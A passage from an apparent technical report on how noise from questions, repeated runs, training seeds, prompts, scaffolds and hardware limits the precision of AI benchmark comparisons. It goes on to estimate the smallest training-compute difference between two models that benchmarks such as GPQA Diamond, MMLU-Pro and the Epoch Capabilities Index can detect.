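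The gap between the best and worst of ten scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination. For example, DeepSWE-preview averaged 31.4% with its usual settings on one scaffold, but single runs scored between 28.8% and 32.4%. The gap between extremes exaggerates the typical error because it tends to grow with the number of runs. The standard deviation between runs, a better measure, ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5.

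At temperature 0, the standard deviation fell for none of the six pairings of model and scaffold and rose for four. Outputs can still vary at temperature 0 because computers round numbers slightly differently depending on the order in which they add them, and that order can change with the hardware and with how many requests the server is processing at once. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the model then continues from a different text.

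Bjarnason and colleagues traced one such split between two runs of Qwen3-32B on the same task at temperature 0. The reasoning was identical for 93 tokens, until the model proposed searching for a particular piece of code in one run and checking the source code more generally in the other. In the first run, it looked only in a file it assumed was the right one and inserted its change in a place that broke the program. In the second, it searched the whole directory, read more of the code and solved the task. Runs generally split early. For DeepSWE-preview, the median split came at token 5 at temperature 1 and at token 56 at temperature 0, in runs many times longer.

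Setting the temperature to 0 also changed what the test measured. DeepSWE-preview's average fell from 31.4% to 20.4%, a drop far larger than the noise the setting was supposed to remove.

Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer tasks to make runs vary more, though they did not compare tasks of different lengths. Answer variance still can't exceed p(1 − p), so on 500 tasks the standard deviation between runs can't exceed about 2.2 points if chance affects each task independently.

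They also calculated that, at the median standard deviation, detecting a 2-point difference with 80% power takes nine runs of each agent, and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36. These numbers treat the 500 tasks as fixed, so they cover only answer noise. On the other scaffold, DeepSWE-preview averaged 34.4% with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. By the formula for total error, one run at that score has a standard error of 2.1 points, which leaves about 1.5 points for question noise. The spread between the ten runs doesn't include question noise because they all used the same tasks.

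### Related questions and wrong answers

The formulas so far assume that questions are independent, and on many tests they aren't. MGSM, a mathematics test, has 2,500 questions, but they are 250 problems in ten languages each. A model that misunderstands a problem in French will probably misunderstand it in German too. If a test has groups of m questions and the results within a group have correlation r, the variance grows by a factor of

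1 + (m − 1)r.

Miller measured the effect with Anthropic's models. On MGSM, accounting for the groups raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points, which corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.28 between scores on questions in the same group. On DROP, which asks 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error roughly tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34 points, so the questions provide about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. The increase can be smaller in a paired comparison if both models do badly on the same passages, but it doesn't generally disappear. Wang's figures don't account for it, so the rule of thumb is too optimistic for tests with grouped questions.

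Wrong answer keys cause a different kind of error, which can reverse the ranking of two models. The harm is small if every competent model loses the same 5% of marks, since a true gap of 4 points shrinks only to about 3.8. But a wrong key may match a common mistake, so that the weaker model gains the mark and the stronger one loses it. On a 500-question test, 25 such questions could turn a 5-point lead into a 5-point deficit. Pairing doesn't correct this, and repeating the test would only make the tester more confident in the wrong result. The remedy is to check by hand the questions on which the two models disagree.

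### When the best models have nearly solved the test

In a paired comparison with one answer per question, all the information about which model is better comes from the questions on which they disagree. If one model gets everything right and the other misses five questions, the result is not significant at the 5% level, even on a test of 5,000 questions, because two equally good models would split five disagreements 5–0 in one direction or the other about 6% of the time. To detect a difference between such models, the test needs more questions that are hard enough for at least one of them to fail.

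A test can quickly run short of such questions, as METR's measurements in 2026 show. METR reports a model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. Estimating it requires both tasks the model solves and tasks it fails. In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. For Claude Opus 4.5, the top of the 95% interval fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times.

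The improvement ended with the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5 and had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives its 95% interval as 5.3 to 66 hours, so the upper bound was now 5.5 times the estimate. Understanding AI explains that the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which left too few failures to set a firm upper limit. METR runs each task six to eight times, and more runs would not have supplied the missing failures.

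A few tasks could therefore change the result substantially. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) recalculated the horizons without the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the set. Most models' horizons changed by 5 to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from 12 hours to 7, almost entirely because of a handful of machine-learning research tasks. METR treats the choice of tasks as the main source of uncertainty, and it resamples whole families of tasks so that its intervals account for related ones.

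The human times attached to the tasks also add error. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR lacked valid timings for 29% of the 228 tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times widens the intervals around the time horizons by 14%.

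Two models with wide individual intervals may still be distinguishable. METR calculates each model's interval separately, but the models attempt the same tasks, so much of the error is shared and a paired comparison could separate them. Pairing helps little when both models solve nearly every task, because their results can differ on only a few tasks.

By May 2026 METR had marked all horizons above 16 hours as unreliable with that set of tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's November update added much longer tasks. These are again hard enough for the strongest models to fail, but they are also harder to time. Cotra notes that METR already relied on estimated human times more often for its long tasks than for its short ones.

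## Variation between training runs and between test set-ups

Asking more questions and repeating each one makes a score more precise, but does little to reduce the variation between training runs or between test set-ups. A developer that trained again with the same compute would get a slightly better or worse model, and testing the same model with different software around it could raise or lower its score.

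### Ten models that differ only in their seed

A seed is the number that starts a random number generator. In training, seeds determine the model's initial parameters and the order of its training data. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten 7-billion-parameter models on the same 210 billion tokens in the same order, changing only the seed for the initial parameters. They tested each model at 21 points during training, calculated the standard deviation of the ten scores at each point, and averaged these standard deviations.

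| Benchmark | Questions | Average final score (%) | Standard deviation between seeds (points) | Standard error of one score (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 70.1 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 25.9 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 6,511 | 29.1 | 0.87 | 0.55 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 11.9 | 1.11 | 2.03 |

Madaan and colleagues note that the spread between seeds is generally well below the 95% sampling interval, which extends 0.93 points either side of a HellaSwag score and 4 points either side of a HumanEval score. But those intervals extend 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, and the spread between seeds exceeds one standard error on 5 of the 14 tests, including MMLU.

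The last two columns partly measure the same thing. If a new seed only changed a model's luck on each question independently, the spread between seeds could never exceed the standard error. The HellaSwag results are consistent with this, but the spread on MMLU is too large, so some difference between the seeds must have changed many answers together. These models scored barely above the 25% expected from guessing, so that difference may have been something like a preference for one answer letter rather than knowledge.

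When a tester compares two models, chance in both training runs affects the gap between their scores. The standard deviation of that gap is √2 times the standard deviation between seeds, which comes to 0.3 points on HellaSwag and 1.6 on HumanEval. Adding questions reduces only the part of this variation that comes from chance on individual questions. Training several models at each level of compute and averaging their scores would reduce the rest, but a rival developer normally releases only one.

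Scores based on probabilities are steadier from seed to seed than right-or-wrong scores. Suppose a model trained with one seed gives the correct answer to a two-option question a probability of 49%, and a model trained with another seed gives it 51%. The right-or-wrong score rises from 0 to 1, but the probability score rises by only 0.02. Madaan and colleagues divided each benchmark's average score by its standard deviation between seeds. On the science test ARC Challenge, this ratio was 46 for right-or-wrong scores and 382 for probabilities.

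That comparison makes the probability score look better than it is, because a measure that barely changes between seeds might also barely change between a weak model and a strong one. The average probability score on ARC Challenge was 0.27, just above the 0.25 that an even split between four options would give, although the models answered 40% of the questions correctly.

### Measuring signal as well as noise

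Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, address this problem by also measuring how far apart a benchmark places different models. They define

signal = (highest score − lowest score)/average score

for a group of models trained with similar compute, and

noise = standard deviation of one model's last few checkpoints/their average score.

Scores can change noticeably between checkpoints, the copies of a model that the developer saves during training. ARC Challenge scores spanned 1.7 points over the last 30 checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model, so stopping the run slightly earlier or later could have changed the published result.

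Heineman and colleagues tested whether checkpoint noise can stand in for seed variance by training twenty 1-billion-parameter models, ten with different initial parameters and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks with noisy checkpoints also had large differences between seeds. Checkpoint noise accounted for 82% of the variation between benchmarks in seed variance when the initial parameters differed, and 86% when the data order differed. A developer can therefore estimate seed variance from the checkpoints of a single run, but an outsider who has only the final model cannot.

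The ratio of signal to noise also helped predict which benchmarks rank models correctly. Heineman and colleagues used models trained on 25 text collections and checked how often the ranking of small models matched that of 1-billion-parameter models trained on the same collections. Across benchmarks, the ratio accounted for 63% of the variation in this agreement (R² = 0.626), while neither signal nor noise alone predicted it well.

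Probability-based scores still do better under this fairer measure. Heineman and colleagues scored models by how low a probability they assigned to the correct answer, per byte of its text. This raised the signal-to-noise ratio from 6.6 to 44.8 on ARC Challenge and from 1.2 to 7.0 on GSM8K, an arithmetic test that small models rarely answer correctly. On HellaSwag the ratio rose only from 11.8 to 14.9.

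An inspector should be careful about choosing benchmarks by this ratio. Its signal comes from models trained with similar compute but different data, so a high ratio may mean that a benchmark is very sensitive to data. For detecting extra compute, the useful quantity is the slope divided by the noise.

### Larger models and reinforcement learning

Nobody appears to have published repeated training runs at frontier scale. Even the 7-billion-parameter runs each took about 9 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the draft treaty's cap. At smaller sizes, *PolyPythias* (2025) covers fifty runs of models with 14 to 410 million parameters, which mostly behaved alike, with a few outliers. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports three runs of a 3-billion-parameter model with different seeds, which averaged 54.0, 54.3 and 54.5% over a set of benchmarks.

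Researchers have also repeated reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. These experiments start from one fixed model, so they leave out variation from pre-training. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) gives results for unusually large models. Across three seeds, scores on a coding test had a standard deviation of at most 0.5 points at 32 billion parameters and roughly 0.7 to 1.0 at 7 billion. In *SD-Search* (2026), five runs of a 3-billion-parameter model that answers questions by searching had a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Three runs in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) gave a margin of about 2 points on the level at which performance would flatten out.

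Some of the difference in scores between training runs comes from noise in the evaluation. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) describes three nearly identical training runs of an 8-billion-parameter agent, whose average scores differed by 1.6 points on one group of tests and 2.0 on another. Testing one of the models twice suggested that evaluation noise caused most of the variability on individual benchmarks.

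Scores varied far more in other experiments. In *PRIOR* (2026), the standard deviation of the average score was 0.2 points for one version of a 7-billion-parameter model and 1.1 for another, and the standard deviation on a single chart-reading test was 3.4. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), where AI agents ran the training of a 4-billion-parameter model, most standard deviations were between 1 and 3 points and the largest was 6.9. Each of these figures comes from only three runs, so if scores follow a bell curve, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from half to six times the estimate.

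Run-to-run variation would still matter if its true standard deviation were 0.5 points. The gap between two models would then have a standard error of 0.7 points, even without any noise from the test, so the smallest detectable difference would be 2 points. On GPQA Diamond, where scores rise 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, a 2-point difference corresponds to a compute ratio of about 1.5.

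A standard deviation can also hide an occasional failed run. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek three times, changing only the seed, and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4%. The standard deviation was 4.4 points, almost entirely because of the second run. In that run, 41% of answers lacked the final line that the prompt asked for, compared with 10% and 3% in the others, and the score on logic questions fell by about 20 points. Kirouane and Petrocheilos traced one such swing in the logic score to a model answering "unknown" where it had previously answered "true", and don't regard it as a loss of reasoning ability.

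### Abilities that only some runs acquire

Some abilities divide models into those that have learned them and those that haven't. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) used hundreds of random seeds to train small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, scores clustered near the top and the bottom. The share of models in the top cluster rose gradually with model size, even where the most common score jumped.

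Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern in language models by resetting their final layers to random values and training them further on a mix of news and MMLU questions. Out of 80 versions of a model with 0.5 billion parameters, some never learned to give multiple-choice answers and scored near zero, while the others scored at least as well as guessing. These two clusters remained under a probability-based score, so right-or-wrong marking didn't create them. Every version of a model with 1.5 billion parameters learned the format.

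Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a possible mechanism in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. They studied models of five sizes, with ten seeds each, on tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence of numbers. Some of the smallest models never learned this task, while all ten models did at both 160 million and 410 million parameters. The ability appeared abruptly, when the model's attention (the part that selects which earlier tokens to use) settled into a suitable pattern. Inserting that pattern into a checkpoint from just before the jump produced most of the ability. Larger models learned the patterns sooner and more reliably.

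An average is misleading for abilities like these. If three of ten seeds score 80% on a task and seven score zero, the average is 24% and the standard deviation is about 37 points, but no model scores near 24%. The bell-curve formula for the minimum detectable ratio also doesn't apply. Suppose a larger model has a 70% chance of acquiring the ability and a smaller one has a 30% chance. On a test of that ability alone, the larger model would score higher 49% of the time, the two would tie 42% of the time, and the smaller model would score higher 9% of the time.

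Testing many abilities reduces this risk if models acquire them fairly independently. Both studies used small models or partly reset ones, and it is unknown how often frontier models trained with different seeds would differ in this way. They would surely all learn to repeat a sequence, but they may be barely able to learn harder abilities.

### Set-ups that favour one model

Test conditions include the wording of the prompt, the method of extracting answers, the scaffold, the token budget and the computers that run the test. Their effect on a comparison depends on whether they affect both models equally:

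measured gap = true gap + (set-up effect on B − set-up effect on A) + random error.

Suppose model A scores 60% on a test and model B scores 64%. A clearer prompt that adds 3 points to both leaves the gap at 4 points. A prompt in the style that B's developer used during training might add 3 points to B alone, which would widen the gap to 7 points. Adding more questions would reduce the random error but would not remove the extra 3 points. If scores rise 12 points with each tenfold increase in training compute, a 4-point gap implies a compute ratio of 2.2 and a 7-point gap implies a ratio of 3.8. If A had been trained with more compute than B, the same prompt could hide that difference.

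Different amounts of training alone can produce such an effect. Madaan and colleagues tested models on MMLU in two formats. In the standard format, the model is given four options and picks a letter. In the cloze format, it isn't given the options, and the tester checks which answer text it assigns the highest probability. The 7-billion-parameter models averaged 26% in the standard format and 37% in the cloze format, while the much stronger Llama 3 70B scored 79% and 61%. The gap between them was therefore 53 points in the standard format and 23 in the cloze format. They also found that the format in which a 13-billion-parameter model scored higher changed during a single training run, at about 800 billion tokens.

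### Prompts and answer extraction

Researchers have long reported that small changes to a prompt can alter scores and even rankings. In an example from *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025), labelling the options with numbers instead of letters reversed the ranking of four models on ARC Challenge. Hua, Tang and colleagues argue that much of this sensitivity comes from poor scoring. A program that accepts only one exact form of an answer will mark a correct answer wrong if a new prompt leads the model to phrase it differently.

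Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks with twelve prompt templates each. With the usual scoring method, which uses the probability a model assigns to each option, Gemma 2's score on ARC Challenge ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. The standard deviation fell to 0.5 points when another language model judged whether Gemma 2's written answers meant the same as the correct ones. The average correlation between rankings of four models under different prompts rose from 0.30 to 0.92. On the mathematics benchmark MATH, where the existing scoring program already recognised equivalent expressions, the correlation was 0.96 with either method.

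The argument is convincing for large swings like Gemma's, but better scoring doesn't remove all the variation. On GPQA Diamond, the correlation for the same four models rose only from 0.15 to 0.50. Human markers also found that a model was consistently right or consistently wrong across all twelve prompts on only 52% of the sampled GPQA questions. If the changes between prompts go in both directions, they mostly average out over a long test, as answer noise does. Poor answer extraction doesn't average out, because it repeatedly penalises the model that follows the expected format less often.

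### Scaffolds

Agents' scores also vary with the scaffold, the software around the model. In one example from *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on the programming test SWE-bench Pro with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Anthropic's own Claude Code. Many such comparisons use one run per scaffold, so part of the difference may be due to chance.

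In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) compared the effect of switching scaffolds with the variation between reruns of the same scaffold. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and the much simpler mini-SWE-agent. On 45 hard software tasks, a median of 13% of tasks changed outcome, both when they switched scaffolds and when they reran the same one. On a larger set of 445 tasks, they could rule out a difference of more than 5 points in eight of twelve comparisons between two scaffolds.

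The exceptions depended on the model. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other two scaffolds, apparently because it didn't continue answers cut off at the length limit. In the first runs on the larger set, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash led Qwen3.8-27B by 3 points in mini-SWE-agent and by 13 in OpenCode. An inspector who used only OpenCode would have greatly overestimated the difference between the models.

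*InfoOrgBench* (2026), a test of organising scattered information, likewise shows mostly small effects. For seven of nine models, scores differed by at most 2.3 points between scaffolds, and the largest difference was 5.3 points, for Claude Haiku 4.5. Models differed from each other far more, with average scores spanning 27 points. On such a test, a poor choice of scaffold would rarely make a weak model look strong, but it could easily reverse the order of two similar models.

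Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, put the distinction between shared and unequal effects into a formula. If every model attempts the same tasks in the same scaffolds, the error variance in comparing them is

V_task/(number of tasks) + V_scaffold/(number of scaffolds) + V_rest/(tasks × scaffolds).

V_task measures how much particular models do better or worse on particular tasks than their overall ability suggests, and V_scaffold measures the same for scaffolds. V_rest covers the remaining variation. A scaffold that helps every model equally adds nothing to V_scaffold, because the formula uses log-odds and equal shifts cancel. If the tester uses only one scaffold, adding tasks does not reduce the V_scaffold term.

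For 22 agent benchmarks, the method shows that adding unlimited tasks would have raised the reliability of model rankings by at most about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Agreement between the rankings from two scaffolds ranged from 0.15 to 0.85 across the benchmarks. These estimates are uncertain because nine of the benchmarks had only two or three scaffolds each.

Adding scaffolds shrinks the second term, because an advantage that would be fixed with a single scaffold can vary randomly across many and average out. This works only if the scaffolds as a group are fair to both models. Ten scaffolds designed around one company's models could all favour those models.

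### Hardware, memory and time limits

The computers that run a test can also affect scores. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* measured this on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that agents carry out through a command line. Anthropic varied only the processor and memory limits, keeping the model, scaffold and tasks the same. Strict limits, which stopped a task as soon as it exceeded its allowance, led to infrastructure failures in 5.8% of cases, compared with 0.5% without limits. The model scored 6 points higher without limits.

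Most of that gain came from the agent using the extra resources for new approaches, such as installing large software packages. Tripling the resource allowance removed most of the crashes, but the change in score was within the range of chance because the model would have failed most of the affected tasks anyway. Raising the allowance further added almost 4 points. On SWE-bench, a fivefold increase in memory added only 1.5 points.

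Such limits can favour one model over another. On one statistics task, some models began by installing standard data-analysis tools and ran out of memory before writing any of the solution, while others wrote the necessary mathematics themselves and stayed within the limit. Anthropic advises treating leads of less than 3 points on such tests with scepticism unless the set-ups are documented and matched. Its staff have also seen scores change with the time of day, probably because busy servers respond more slowly, but they haven't measured this formally.

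Terminal-Bench 4.0 uses resource limits chosen by Anthropic's method and allows eight hours per task. The strongest models now rarely run out of time, but Claude Sonnet 5 still sometimes reached the time or output token limit. It used 21.6 billion tokens over the whole test, while Claude Opus 5 used 6.5 billion. The same limits therefore affected Sonnet 5 more than Opus 5.

Even scores based on probabilities depend slightly on hardware. *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?* (Wu, Heo and Tan, 2026) reports that running the same model on a different type of chip changed its loss by up to 0.0045 bits per byte. The paper's largest model used roughly 86 times as much training compute as its smallest, and their losses differed by 0.24 bits per byte. At that average rate, a shift of 0.0045 is equivalent to about 9% more compute. Testing the models being compared in one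 session on the same chips largely cancels this shift.

Matching conditions in this way is enough when a set-up affects both models equally. Otherwise, it is fairer to give each model the prompt, scaffold and limits that suit it best, but finding these takes effort and knowledge of the model. A rival developer has that knowledge about its own model, but has little reason to share it if it wants the model to look weaker.

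## The smallest detectable ratio between models built the same way

When two models are built and tested the same way, the gap between their scores depends only on compute and chance. The smallest compute ratio a test can detect is 10^(d/s), where s is the score gained per tenfold increase in compute and d is 2.8 standard errors of the gap. The ratios below are calculated from published slopes and question counts, because nobody appears to have measured detection rates directly. They assume a 5% false-alarm rate, 80% power, normally distributed errors, independent questions and a constant slope between the two models.

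### GPQA Diamond, with 198 questions

Suppose both models score about 50% on GPQA Diamond, and scores rise 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, as Denain found. The standard error of one score is √(0.25/198), or 3.55 points. If the models answered separate sets of 198 questions, the standard error of the gap would be 5.0 points and d would be 14.1 points. The minimum detectable ratio would be 10^(14.1/12), or about 15.

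By Wang's rule of thumb, giving both models the same questions reduces the standard error of the gap between their scores to about that of a single score. The smallest detectable gap, d, is then 9.9 points, which corresponds to a compute ratio of about 7. The threefold difference in compute in the opening example would produce a gap of 5.7 points, which this test would detect only 36% of the time.

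Repeated answers help much more. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, Wang found that the paired question error between finished models was typically less than half the answer error. If the question error is exactly half the answer error on GPQA Diamond, sixteen answers per question halve the standard error of the gap. Then d is 5.0 points, the smallest detectable ratio is 2.6, and the chance of detecting a threefold surplus is 90%.

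Sixteen answers per question is realistic, since Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on this test. But the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average score of 55% still had a standard error of about 3 points, compared with 3.5 for a single run. Most of the remaining error was question noise, which only a paired comparison would cancel.

The smallest detectable ratio also depends on the assumption that the models find the same questions hard. Under Miller's assumptions, where the two models' chances of success have a correlation of only 0.5 across questions, the ratio is 12 with one answer per question and 3 with unlimited answers. The correlation should be higher for models built the same way, but a tester would have to check.

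These ratios hold only if both models are evaluated with the same set-up. Anthropic reported a GPQA Diamond score of 65% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 10 points more than Epoch AI measured for the same version, and Epoch AI attributes the difference to evaluation settings. At 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, 10 points correspond to a compute ratio of 6.8. A tester who compared one model's published score with their own measurement of another could therefore find an about sevenfold compute surplus where there was none.

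The same formula can be turned round to find how many questions a test needs. For paired models near 50% that answer each question once,

number of questions = (140/(s × log10(compute ratio)))².

With a slope of 12, it takes about 600 questions to detect a threefold difference in training compute, 1,500 to detect a twofold difference, and 4,400 to detect a 50% difference. Halving the slope quadruples the number of questions needed in each case.

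### MMLU-Pro, with about 12,000 questions

Mertens and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in compute raises the log-odds of a correct answer on MMLU-Pro by 0.79. Near a score of 50%, one unit of log-odds corresponds to about 25 points, so a tenfold increase in compute adds about 20 points. With 12,000 questions, the standard error of one score is 0.46 points. If the standard error of the paired difference between two models is the same, the smallest detectable difference in score, d, is 1.3 points, and the minimum detectable compute ratio is about 1.2. The scores are corrected for guessing, which makes the errors slightly larger but doesn't change the rounded ratio.

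At this precision, the luck of the training run matters more than the choice of questions. Suppose retraining with a new seed changes a model's score by a standard deviation of 0.5 points, a little less than Madaan and colleagues measured on the original MMLU. The standard error of the gap becomes

√(0.46² + 0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.84 points,

which makes d 2.4 points and the ratio 1.3. Even unlimited questions would lower it only to 1.26. Training three models at each level of compute and averaging their scores would lower it to about 1.2.

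A compute ratio of 1.3 is smaller than the average difference between two estimates of one run's compute, which Erben and colleagues found to be a factor of 1.4.

The smallest detectable ratio increases as models approach the top of the scale. At a corrected score of 90%, the slope is only 7 points per tenfold increase in training compute. If the standard deviation across seeds is still 0.5 points, the smallest detectable ratio is 2.0.

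### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI gives GPT-5.5 a 90% interval 5.0 points wide on the ECI. A 90% interval on a bell curve spans 3.29 standard errors, so the standard error is 1.5 points. If two models have intervals this wide and independent errors, the standard error of the gap between them is 2.2 points and d is 6.1 points. At the average slope of the three Llama families, 9.2 points per tenfold increase in training compute, the minimum detectable ratio is 4.6. With intervals 4.5 points wide, like that of Gemini 3.7 Flash, the ratio is 3.9.

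The index is built from dozens of benchmarks but is less sensitive than MMLU-Pro alone, because the two errors measure different things. The error on MMLU-Pro covers only question and answer noise on that test. The index estimates a model's general capability, and models often do better on one benchmark than their results on others would suggest. Epoch AI allows for this with a separate noise term for each benchmark.

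The assumption of independent errors is doubtful, though, because Epoch AI measures every model relative to the index's two anchors, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Uncertainty about GPT-5's position tends to shift the scores of all models above it together, and the shift largely cancels when a tester subtracts one score from another. For two similar models tested on the same benchmarks, 4.6 is therefore probably too high.

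An analyst could make a better estimate with the 500 resampled versions of the index that Epoch AI used in its September 2026 analysis, by subtracting one model's score from the other's in each version and measuring how much the 500 differences vary. Seed variance would still have to be added, because the resampling doesn't capture it.

### How the slope changes the results

The slopes are less certain than the standard errors, so the table uses three for each evaluation. For GPQA Diamond, they are 9, 12 and 15. Denain's 12 points is a pooled slope, and on the ECI the pooled slope is about a third steeper than the slope within a family. If the same is true on GPQA Diamond, the slope within a family is about 9. For MMLU-Pro, the table uses 10, 20 and 30, roughly the 95% interval around the estimate by Mertens and colleagues. For the ECI, it uses 6.6, 9.2 and 11, the range among the Llama families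 in Ho and colleagues' data.

| Comparison | d (points) | Ratio at low slope | Ratio at central slope | Ratio at high slope |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA Diamond, separate questions | 14.1 | 37 | 15 | 8.7 |
| GPQA Diamond, same questions | 9.9 | 13 | 6.7 | 4.6 |
| GPQA Diamond, same questions, 16 answers each | 5.0 | 3.6 | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| MMLU-Pro, sampling error only | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
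| MMLU-Pro, with seed variance | 2.4 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| ECI, independent errors | 6.1 | 8.3 | 4.6 | 3.6 |

A more precise test also makes the smallest detectable ratio less sensitive to the slope. From the low slope to the high slope, the ratio for GPQA Diamond with separate questions falls from 37 to 8.7, while the ratio for MMLU-Pro stays below 2 across the same range. An inspector who can't find out the slope should therefore use more questions and collect more repeated answers.

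### Why loss could reveal smaller ratios

Loss on unseen text may be more sensitive than any of these tests. Each token serves as a question, scored by the probability the model assigned to it instead of as right or wrong, and a tester can easily collect millions of tokens.

In the earlier example, the reducible part of the loss was 0.2 out of 1.9 and doubling compute shrank it by 10%, so 10% more compute lowers the loss by 0.0028. If the difference between two models' losses varies from token to token with a standard deviation of 0.5, the average difference over 10 million independent tokens has a standard error of 0.00016. The smallest detectable difference, d, is then 0.00044, so 1.5% more compute would be detectable. Tokens from the same document are correlated, which makes the true standard error larger, but a 4.5% increase in compute would be detectable even if the error were three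 times as large.

Seed variance then sets the limit, as it does on MMLU-Pro. If the loss varied across seeds with a standard deviation of 0.001, the minimum detectable ratio would be 1.14, and at 0.002 it would be 1.3. These standard deviations are illustrative, and a developer would have to measure the real value on its own models. Loss has a clear advantage over a long benchmark only if that value is small.

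A rival usually can't make this measurement, because many commercial services don't return the probabilities required. A rival can compute them for a downloadable model, but the developer has normally trained that model further to hold conversations and follow instructions. This changes how well the model predicts ordinary text, so its loss no longer lies on the curve from the original training. The rival also has to find text that was in neither model's training data, which is hard without seeing the data. Above all, a rival rarely has a second model built the same way to compare with.

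### Checks against real models

Meta has published the sizes of its Llama models and how much text it trained them on, so the ratios of their training compute are fairly well known. The table compares the gaps in Epoch AI's September 2026 scores with the gaps expected from a slope of 9.2. In the first LLaMA family, Meta trained the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models on 1 trillion tokens and the two larger ones on 1.4 trillion. The ratios for the other families are based on the assumption that all sizes in a family were trained on the same number of tokens.

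| Models | Compute ratio | Predicted gap (ECI points) | Actual gap (ECI points) | Standard error if errors are independent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1, 70B and 405B | 5.8 | 7.0 | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B and 405B | 51 | 15.7 | 13.6 | 5.6 |
| LLaMA, 7B and 65B | 13 | 10.2 | 13.8 | 6.6 |
| LLaMA, 33B and 65B | 2.0 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 5.5 |
| Llama 2, 13B and 34B | 2.6 | 3.8 | −1.0 | 5.9 |

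Llama 3.1 70B scores 125.5, with an interval from 120.1 to 127.3, and the 405B model scores 129.0, with an interval from 124.7 to 130.8. The 405B model used five or six times as much training compute, but the intervals overlap and the gap is only 1.2 standard errors. With intervals this wide, the minimum detectable ratio is 7.4, and a ratio of 5.8 would be detected about 69% of the time. The gap was also half the predicted size, which suggests either chance or a shallower slope among larger models, but one pair is not enough to tell which.

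Older and weaker models have wider intervals because fewer of the index's benchmarks suit them. The same calculation gives a minimum detectable ratio of about 100 for the 7B and 65B models of the first LLaMA family. The ratio of 4.6 therefore applies to models like GPT-5.5, not to every model in the index.

But the scores of the first LLaMA family are much more orderly than you would expect from their intervals. All four models rank in order of compute, which would happen by chance one time in 24 if they were equally capable. A straight line through their scores misses them by only about 0.5 points, although each score has a standard error of 4 to 5 points.

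Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder models show the same pattern. Epoch AI lists six sizes, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and each larger model scores higher. The smallest model scores far below the rest. Assuming that the other five were trained on the same amount of text, a line through their scores misses them by about 1 point, compared with standard errors of 4 to 7 points.

This is good evidence that much of the published error is common to models in a family and cancels when a tester compares them. If the independent error were 0.5 to 1 point per model, the smallest detectable ratio would be between 1.7 and 2.7 at a slope of 9.2. Llama 2 is a counterexample, because its 34B model scores a point below the 13B one despite using 2.6 times the compute, and the four Llama 2 scores miss their line by 3.4 points. With errors of that size, the smallest detectable ratio would be almost 30. Each estimate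 of scatter comes from only four or five models, so the smallest ratio the index can detect between models built the same way remains uncertain.

GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 are a poorer check, because OpenAI hasn't published the training compute of either. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o scores 129.4 and GPT-4.5 scores 137.6. Their intervals don't overlap, and the gap of 8.3 points is 3.6 standard errors even if the errors are independent. If the two models shared a recipe, the gap would imply a compute ratio of about 8, or from 6 to 18 depending on which Llama slope is used. But OpenAI released them nine months apart, so their recipes may well differ, and a better recipe would account for some of the gap.

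Outside estimates of compute are too uncertain to confirm the figure of 8. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which explains how the institute fills gaps in its database, gives 90% ranges of a factor of 3 either way for "confident" estimates, 10 for "likely" ones and 31 for "speculative" ones. It classes the GPT-4 estimate as speculative. If two models' estimates were each uncertain by a factor of 31, with independent errors, the ratio between them would be uncertain by a factor of about 130 either way.

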